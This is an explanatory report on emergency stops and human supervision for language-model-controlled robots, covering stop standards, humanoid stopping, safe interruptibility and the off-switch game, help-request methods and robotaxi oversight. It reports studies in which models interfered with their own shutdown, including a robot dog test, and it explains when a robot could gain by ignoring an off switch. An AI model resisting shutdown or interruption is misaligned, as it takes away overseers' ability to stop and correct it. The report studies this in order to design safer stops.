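If a model rarely reconsiders once the robot is moving, a person or a sensor has to be able to interrupt it. The interruption might be an emergency stop or a remark that the soup should go to the other table. The simplest design passes both to the agent loop as new information and lets the model decide how to respond. This helps when stopping immediately would be unsafe, since the model may have detected, for example, that the robot is holding a hot pan. But safety engineers generally want a stop to bypass the model, which may respond too slowly, misunderstand the request or carry on with the task.

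### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. The last column applies them to an arm carrying a cup.

| Category | What happens to the power | The arm with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Stops abruptly when the brakes catch the joints |
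| 1 | It stays on while the machine slows down, then goes off | Slows under control, then rests on its brakes |
| 2 | It stays on during the stop and afterwards | Slows under control, and the motors hold it in place |

Category 0 relies least on working software, but it gives up control of the movement. *Definitions*, from the motor-drive maker Schneider Electric, warns people to stay out of the area while an unpowered machine coasts to rest. Category 2 makes it easy to resume the movement, but a fault could set the arm moving again because the motors still have power. According to *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergency stops and Category 2 is not.

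Ending an emergency stop with the power off makes sense for a machine that is harmless without power, which is true of most factory machines but not of some robots.

### When cutting the power does the harm

A gripper that needs power to squeeze will drop a hot pan when the power goes off. A gripper that a spring or screw keeps closed will hold on to the pan, but would also hold on to a trapped hand. A good stop would keep the pan level and in the gripper until the robot or a person could put it down. Standards give little help with such loads. The scope of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot applications, excludes household use and dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal (ISO, 2025).

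A walking humanoid is even harder to stop safely, because it stays upright only while its controller keeps correcting its balance. If someone cuts its power with a stop button, it falls, possibly onto that person. Siemens researchers Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. They built a small factory cell to see how much of a humanoid's stopping system existing methods can assess.

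In the cell, a Unitree G1 moved small cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed its beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent the robot a wireless command to come to a balanced standstill.

For comparison, Ding and colleagues used a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machinery, in which two monitored switches cut the power. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use. Engineers can calculate similar rates for the humanoid's light curtain and safety controller, but nobody has such a rate for the last step, in which the robot's balancing software has to receive the command and bring the robot to rest.

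That last step is also slow. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can tip it over. The halt took 0.3 to 1 second, and Ding and colleagues put the whole response at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. If the wireless link used up its full time limit, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. The researchers also broke the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable standstill every time. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still complete twelve in a row without falling about 7% of the time.

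Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this halt to Category 1. The comparison works only if the power eventually goes off, and the robot would have to sit down or lean on something first. If the motors have to keep it standing, the halt is closer to Category 2, which wenglor rules out for emergencies.

A preset stop can also go wrong because of what the robot is doing at the time. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a stop that brings a G1 to an upright stance with its arms in a fixed position. They simulated it from thousands of evenly spaced moments in a task where the robot took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. About 28% of the stops ended in a collision or a fall. In these failures, the legs usually stayed in place and the arms hit something on the way to their final position, so picking and placing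 were riskier than walking. The stopping controller did not account for the robot's surroundings, and one that did would probably do better.

Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from the robot's current state whether the stop would succeed. A robot could use this prediction to stop while it can still do so safely. On data from the real robot, the network detected 94% of the unsafe moments but flagged 30% of the safe ones. With a stricter setting in simulation, it detected over 99% of unsafe moments and flagged 38% of safe ones. The researchers argue that this detection rate meets a recognised industrial safety level. Three of them also worked on the Siemens cell, and the later paper states more cautiously that a learned monitor can't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

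ISO 25785-1, which ISO lists as a committee draft, will cover mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its text on the proposal that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal robots doesn't apply in factories. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may be ready in mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces closed to the public, so it won't cover humanoids in homes.

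### How much distance a slow reaction needs

A stop protects people only if the robot is still by the time they reach it. The usual formula for the distance this requires comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed that specification, and the distance calculation now has its own binding annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula as

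$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. With a reaction time $T_r$ and a stopping time $T_s$, the constant version is $1.6\,(T_r + T_s)$ metres, which assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, or its speed times $T_r$.
- $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance.
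- $C$ is how far a hand or arm can get past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

The related standard for placing light curtains uses the same walking speed, and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic figures for a small robot arm. The arm moves towards the person at up to 0.3 metres per second and stops in 0.15 seconds. $C$ is 8 cm, and each measurement error is 2 cm. If the arm brakes evenly, it travels about 2 cm while stopping. The table compares a reaction time of 0.1 seconds with one of two seconds, which represents a stop that has to wait for a model's answer.

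| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person approaching | 0.40 m | 3.44 m |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 0.03 m | 0.60 m |
| Robot braking | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| Reach past the sensor and measurement errors | 0.12 m | 0.12 m |
| Total | 0.57 m | 4.18 m |

In a kitchen four metres across, the slower robot would have to stand still whenever anyone else was in the room. Each extra second of reaction time adds 1.9 metres to the required distance, so one of GPT-6 Astra's 18-second calls would require about 35 metres. Slowing the arm hardly reduces this distance, because most of it comes from the person walking. A separate method in the standard permits contact if the robot's force stays below certain limits, but that wouldn't make it safe for a robot holding a knife or a hot pan to bump into someone.

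The Siemens humanoid falls between the two columns. A person can walk 1.76 metres during its 1.1-second response, which is longer than the shorter side of its cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. People can also approach a mobile robot from any side, and BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) lists a new calculation for that situation.

### Cancelling a skill

Most interruptions aren't emergencies. If the owner says "the other cup", a model has to interpret the words, as Hi Robot's upper model does with spoken corrections. But the new decision has no effect until the running skill ends or can be cancelled.

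Lima and colleagues' robots at DFKI checked for events only between actions. If such a robot drives for 30 seconds at half a metre per second, a request that arrives at a random moment will wait 15 seconds on average, while the robot covers 7.5 metres. Lima and colleagues suggest two solutions. Engineers can run an event monitor alongside each skill and make the skills cancellable, although most software for language-model agents has no general way to interrupt a tool call once it has started. Alternatively, engineers can divide long actions into short segments and check for events after each one. Checking every two seconds would cut the average wait to one second, but short segments take more coordination, and the robot must be able to pause safely at the end of each one.

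Engineers also have to decide what cancelling means for each skill. To cancel a pour, the robot has to turn the jug upright. To cancel a grasp, it can open its fingers if the cup is still on the counter, but if it has already lifted the cup, it should put the cup back first. A skill's termination condition doesn't guarantee that the robot can safely stay where the skill leaves it. A cancellable skill therefore needs its own exit movements, and the planner shouldn't start another skill until they have finished.

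### What to check before resuming

After an interruption, the robot's memory describes the scene as it was before. Someone may have moved the cup, and the stop itself may have shaken it loose. Ding and colleagues warn that a stop in the middle of handling an object can leave the object in an unknown state. Before resuming, the robot should check at least:

- why it stopped, and whether the cause has gone
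- where its base and arm are, since someone may have pushed them
- whether its hand still holds the object
- where the other objects and any people are
- whether the user still wants the task done

The robot can then resume at the latest point in the plan whose conditions still hold, as PLANEX1 did, but it should check those conditions against new sensor readings.

The DFKI screwdriver trial illustrates why the cause of a stop matters. After the user released the emergency stop, the robot tried to pick up the same screwdriver again before the user asked for the drill. The model had detected that the arm was disabled, but apparently not that the user had stopped it because of the planned grasp.

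In a more successful trial, a cable on the arm pulled tight while the robot was grasping a bleach bottle, which triggered the emergency stop. The robot paused, accepted help from the user and finished the job. It then went back to the first table to check that nothing was left, because it had not looked there for some time.

After an emergency stop in the Siemens cell, the humanoid can't walk again until someone releases the button and an operator confirms a reset.

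### Whether a robot has a reason to resist

A stop command that goes through the model works only if the model acts on it. Two theoretical results describe when a reward-maximising machine would have no incentive to resist being stopped.

The first is safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and carries it in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fetching earns a reward of 1, sorting earns 0.6, and rain interrupts half the fetching trips, which then earn nothing. Fetching averages 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. In the same way, a robot could learn to avoid the person who stops it.

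Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \theta I(h)\,\pi_{\text{stop}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $I(h)$ is 1 when someone calls for an interruption and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. $\pi$ is the robot's own policy, and $\pi_{\text{stop}}$ is the behaviour that replaces it. A learner is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, even as $\theta$ gradually approaches 1. Q-learning, a standard way of learning from reward, already has this property, because it values each situation by the best action available there, even if the robot takes a different one.

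The result assumes that the learner keeps exploring every situation often enough despite the interruptions. A robot that can fall down the stairs or break the only cup may not get to try again. The property also concerns learning, and the language models in most agent loops don't learn while the robot is working.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that is unsure what its owner wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it is about to throw out a carton of milk. It estimates an 80% chance that the milk is spoiled and a 20% chance that the owner still wants it. Throwing the milk out is worth 1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 0.8 if the owner always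 decides correctly, because the owner will switch the robot off before it throws out milk they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational owner, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot considers it possible that the action is good and possible that it is bad. The result therefore assumes that the robot is uncertain about what the owner wants, and that the owner chooses reasonably well. If the owner decides wrongly with probability $q$, waiting for permission to throw out the milk is worth

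$$0.8(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.8 - 1.2q$$

If the owner is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. A robot that is certain the milk is spoiled does better by ignoring the switch if the owner ever makes a mistake. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

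The game also gives switching off a value of zero, whatever the robot is doing. For a humanoid in mid-stride, the value could be well below zero. Even a robot designed purely to benefit its owner could then have a good reason to delay the stop, unless the stop ends in a safe position.

### The robot dog

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol. When the model saw a person trigger the shutdown, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this resistance less common in simulation but did not end it. With only ten physical trials, the true rate for the physical robot could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

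Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran a much larger test without a robot in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In over 100,000 trials, thirteen models received a warning of shutdown in the middle of a simple task. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to. The models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This matters for robots because engineers usually put safety rules in the system prompt.

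Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that unclear instructions explain this behaviour better than any drive for self-preservation. A model told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown may not be able to tell which takes priority. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small replication by one of its participants. OpenAI's o4-mini prevented the shutdown in about 15% of 100 trials, although the prompt asked it to allow one. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, the model did not prevent it in any of another 100 trials.

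The explanation fits some models better than others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the resistance rate in Schlatter and colleagues' tests was 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but 72% for Grok 4, when the user's message contained a clear request. The paper argues that most of the results for the other twelve models are evidence against widespread resistance. All the models named in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

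Which side is right makes little difference for an emergency stop. People will go on giving robots unclear instructions, and a robot that keeps moving because it misjudged their priorities is as dangerous as one that keeps moving for any other reason. In the robot dog test, the model could interfere because the shutdown depended on software within its reach.

### Where the stop belongs

The evidence strongly favours a stop that bypasses the model. A button or sensor should signal a fast safety controller directly. Like the backup in the Simplex architecture, this controller can be simple enough for engineers to verify. The model should receive a report of the stop and its cause, but have no way to delay or cancel the stop. It can still send extra stop requests, for example when it detects a toddler heading for the stove.

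The main objection is that a simple controller can't always determine which way of stopping is safe. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, report that a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian along the street because its software misjudged the situation and pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to stop. The accident supports the view that the right way to stop depends on the situation, but it also illustrates the danger of letting software choose during the emergency.

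A robot could make part of the judgement in advance. Before the robot lifts the hot pan, the model could choose a clear surface nearby and send its position to the safety controller, then update the choice as the robot moves. If the robot had to stop, the controller would put the pan down there, or hold it level if the surface was no longer free. The model could take several seconds to choose without delaying the stop. Humanoids would still depend on their balancing software, and until engineers can estimate how often it fails, the surest protection is to keep people out of falling range.

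Corrections like "the other cup" can stay in the agent loop, provided that the skills are cancellable.

### Three hundred stops

Researchers could test these routes by interrupting robots at random moments during real tasks, including mid-stride, mid-pour and just after a grasp. They would send each stop command to the model as a message, to the running skill as a cancellation, or directly to the safety controller. They would record how long the robot took to stop, how far it moved, whether it fell or dropped anything, and whether it resumed correctly. Padded floors and pans of cold water would limit the damage from failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one stop in 100 ends in a fall, they would need about 300 stops in a row without a fall.

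A separate experiment could test how much of the resistance comes from unclear instructions. Researchers would have current models control the same physical robot and vary only whether the prompt ranks stopping above the task and whether that rule is in the system prompt or the user's message. Detecting a drop in resistance from 30% to 10% would take about 60 trials of each version. If resistance disappeared with clear wording but returned when ordinary users gave the instructions, engineers would have to write the priority into every robot's prompt. If it persisted with clear wording, they would also need a way to cancel a skill without going through the model.

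## Human supervision of robots that act continuously

A stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. When a robot works for hours, it matters how much human attention the robot needs and when. Companies that hope to run large fleets need one person to be able to supervise dozens of robots. Critics suspect that people already do more of the work than the companies admit, and that robots that decide when to ask for help will sometimes fail to ask.

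A person can approve each step before the robot takes it, answer when the robot asks for help, watch the robot and intervene, or review its records afterwards.

### What each kind of supervision costs

If a robot makes a decision every second, and a person needs five seconds to look at the camera image, read the proposal and press "yes", then approving the 3,600 decisions in an hour of robot work takes five hours. The robot stands still for all of that time, so half an hour of washing up would take three hours. A robot that is pouring or balancing can't stand still between decisions at all. Even if the person could approve decisions faster, they would probably stop looking closely if only one proposal in 1,000 were bad.

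The table compares this with the alternatives, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Kind of supervision | Human attention per hour of robot work | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every decision | 5 hours | Rare bad proposals among thousands of good ones |
| Approving every skill, one each 20 seconds | 15 minutes | Slips and collisions while a skill is running |
| Answering four requests of 30 seconds each | 2 minutes | Mistakes that the robot doesn't notice |
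| Watching all the time | 1 hour | Events that are too fast or too rare for the watcher |
| Reviewing 5% of the recordings | 3 minutes | Anything that needed a response at the time |

Approval still makes sense for a few steps that the robot can't undo, such as throwing away someone's papers. For everything else, only the third and fifth options let one person look after many robots. If each robot needs two minutes of attention an hour, one person could in theory handle 30 robots, but fewer in practice because two may need it at once.

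Remote supervision also adds delay. Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the typical one-way delay between a car and its remote staff is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. With a 250-millisecond delay each way and a remote driver who takes one second to react, a car at 65 miles per hour would travel about 44 metres between sending an image and receiving a command. Waymo's remote staff answer questions but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. The cars do their own emergency braking.

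### How a robot can decide when to ask

Help on request depends on the robot recognising that it needs help. A language model's confidence is a poor guide, since it can be confident and wrong. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented KnowNo, a method that turns this unreliable confidence into a rule for asking with a known error rate. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
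2. A second prompt asks the model which letter is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring letters avoids a bias against long descriptions, which get lower probabilities simply because they contain more words.
3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

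The threshold comes from a technique called conformal prediction. The researchers collect $N$ example situations, label the right option in each, and record the score that the model gave it. If they want the robot to keep the right option with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, they set the threshold at the $k$-th highest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

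In an invented example with nine calibration cases, the right options scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12. For a target of 80%, $k$ is 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30. Someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.46 to the plastic bowl, 0.33 to the metal one, 0.14 to putting in both, and very little to the other options. Two options reach 0.30, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. For "bring me the mug", the model gives 0.80 to the blue mug and 0.15 to the white one. Only the blue mug reaches the threshold, so the robot fetches it without asking.

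With a target of 90%, $k$ is 9 and the threshold falls to 0.12, so the robot now asks about the mugs as well. A higher target makes the robot ask more questions.

The rule works because a new case from the same source, when ranked with the nine calibration cases, is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being in the top eight, in which case the robot keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the robot ask for help more often. In one test, KnowNo planned about as well with GPT-3.5 as with Google's PaLM 2, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

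For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues gave each calibration task the lowest score that the right option received at any step. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, so it doesn't weaken with each added step as separate guarantees for each step would. Labeling the 400 calibration cases took about four hours for multi-step tasks. They also adjusted the threshold so that the guarantee would hold with 99% probability for the calibration cases they had collected.

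### What the guarantee leaves out

KnowNo guarantees only that the right option is usually among those the robot keeps, not that the robot can carry it out. In a real office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. Asking for help was still very useful, because without it the robot chose a correct plan 62% of the time and completed 51% of tasks.

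The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text describes every relevant object, and that new situations resemble the calibration cases. If the researchers calibrate the robot in one kitchen and a customer uses it in another, the 85% may no longer hold. Even in the original kitchen, the 85% is an average over all requests. If 5% of requests were dangerous, the robot could confidently make the wrong choice on every one of them and still meet its target.

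A robot that meets its target success rate may still need someone nearby most of the time. A robot arm using KnowNo to sort toy food by a person's preferences had a planning success rate of 76%, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. The researchers made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so ordinary chores should produce fewer questions.

Two papers from 2026 try to fix these weaknesses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* tries to reduce unnecessary questions. Its model first lists what the person might have meant, such as the left or right hole for a block, and gives each meaning a probability. It then judges separately how well each predicted outcome fits each meaning. With this method, the robot asked less often and still kept the right option in most cases.

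*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets a VLA's threshold for asking for help by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, so it counts execution failures such as missed grasps as well as wrong choices. Task success is closer to what an owner cares about than correct choices alone. But the calibration runs don't show how the threshold will perform on chores or in homes unlike those they covered.

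### How often deployed robots need help

Robotaxis have far more experience with remote help than household robots do, but their operators don't disclose the most useful figure, which is how often the vehicles rely on remote staff. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026, and all seven refused to provide it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The "disengagement" figures from the California Department of Motor Vehicles are not a substitute, because they count how often safety drivers took control during testing.

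The companies were more willing to describe how the help works. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks request advice in situations such as an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck has to reach safety on its own, for example by leaving the freeway. According to May Mobility's reply, its remote staff can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its normal range of behaviour. Tesla is an exception among the seven because its staff can also drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

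Waymo's cars request advice even when they could confidently proceed without it. Unlike a KnowNo robot, which waits for its answer, a Waymo car keeps working on the problem. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers, and that requests per mile have fallen, but it did not give the rate.

Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is about 11,760 agent-hours a week for 400,000 rides, or an average of at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride if the agents spent their whole shifts helping cars. If each request took 20 seconds, agents could answer up to five per ride on average, though the actual number could be close to zero. Waymo therefore has too few agents to drive every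 car remotely, but the staffing figures can't show how often the cars would get stuck without human help.

Remote advice can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Yet every company assured the senator that its vehicles would reject dangerous advice. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover wrong answers because it assumes the answers are accurate, so a robot that asks for help must still check the answer itself.

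Less information is available about household humanoids. 1X, which makes the humanoid NEO, planned to start deliveries by December 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* reports that owners can schedule a 1X employee to remotely help NEO with chores it can't yet do by itself. 1X had not specified which chores those would be. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between what NEO could do then and the autonomy 1X had promised for 2026.

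In China, the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots from GigaAI entered household testing after their launch in May 2026. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) does not report how often people had to help the robots. It cites media reports about robot housekeeping services in general, in which users complained that tidying four books could take more than five minutes and that a robot sometimes spilled water when grasping a mug.

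The kind of help matters as much as how often a robot needs it. A Waymo agent typically gives a few seconds of advice and moves on to another car. An employee who has to control a humanoid through a 20-minute chore is occupied for all 20 minutes and can serve only one home at a time. That may still be a worthwhile service (and a good source of training data), but it doesn't save much labour, and it lets a stranger see inside the house.

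### When the regulator stepped in

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the rides began returning gradually in late July, starting in Phoenix. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

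On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and found that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and it has set no date for doing so.

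Waymo's injury record is very good. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, and says the Route 101 incident involved no collision or injury. The DMV's concern can also be justified, because an average over all driving is weak evidence of safety in a rare situation such as a closed freeway lane, where a car at full speed could hit several road workers. The cars also run similar software, so many of them can make the same mistake, as the three cars on Route 101 apparently did.

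Help on request is weakest when a car doesn't recognise a closure, because nothing prompts it to ask and Waymo's agents aren't watching. Potter does not report whether any of the cars asked for advice. On Interstate 280, a police officer intervened by swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

Review afterwards worked better, although it took two rounds. It suits fleets because rare faults show up in them quickly. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 miles, a car that covers 10,000 miles a year will have it about once a decade. Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would have the fault about 40 times a week. But somebody has to look for the pattern and have the authority to act on it. California could act within a week because Waymo needs a state permit. Household robots have no comparable permit for a regulator to restrict.

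### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The article warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article doesn't require people to approve each step, and it doesn't limit how many robots one person may supervise.

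None of this binds the typical robot maker yet. The Act was originally due to cover AI in regulated products such as machinery from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Under the original text, AI in a machine is high-risk only if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A robot that uses a language model for planning and conventional software for its safety functions might therefore never count as high-risk. Cars come under separate vehicle rules.

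The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more specific about robots that move around by themselves. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete view of what it is doing and an alert when a dangerous situation is developing. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run without the function. This is closer to watching the robot than to helping it on request, because the machine has to report danger even if it doesn't need advice. The regulation also requires some software-based safety systems to keep records of their safety-related decisions for a year, which would help with review.

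However, it excludes household appliances already covered by EU law on electrical or radio equipment, and it isn't clear whether a home humanoid counts as one.

ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard, covers stopping functions, speeds, forces and safeguards, but not how a person should supervise a model that chooses the robot's tasks. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

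Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance, but the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes new state standards for remote staff, broader data reporting, and emergency zones that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter. The new reports could include how often vehicles request remote assistance, a figure that all seven companies withheld.

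### The missing operating data

For every 1,000 hours of work, companies should report how many requests for help their robots made, how many a person answered, how long the answers took and how many answers were wrong. The number of requests alone doesn't show how much attention robots need, because a robot that never asks for help may be very capable or may be failing without detecting it. Companies should also report how often someone, including owners and passers-by, stepped in without a request, and what happened when no one answered a request. Household figures should separate familiar chores from new ones, and the first week in a home from later weeks.

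The most important figure is the share of failures before which the robot asked for help. Reviewers can't calculate this from the robot's own log, because it won't contain the failures that the robot missed. They would have to watch randomly chosen hours of recordings from many homes, with the owners' consent, and find about 385 failures to estimate the share to within five percentage points. If a robot dropped, broke or bumped into something once every five hours, that would take about 1,900 hours of recordings, which 100 robots working eight hours a day would produce in under three days. Serious injuries are much rarer, so measuring those would take reports from whole fleets over months or years.

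One person could reasonably supervise dozens of robots by answering their requests for help if the robots had asked for help before nearly all of their past failures. If they had asked before only half, hiring more people to answer requests would not help with the other half, and the robots would need independent monitors that can stop them or a person watching each one.
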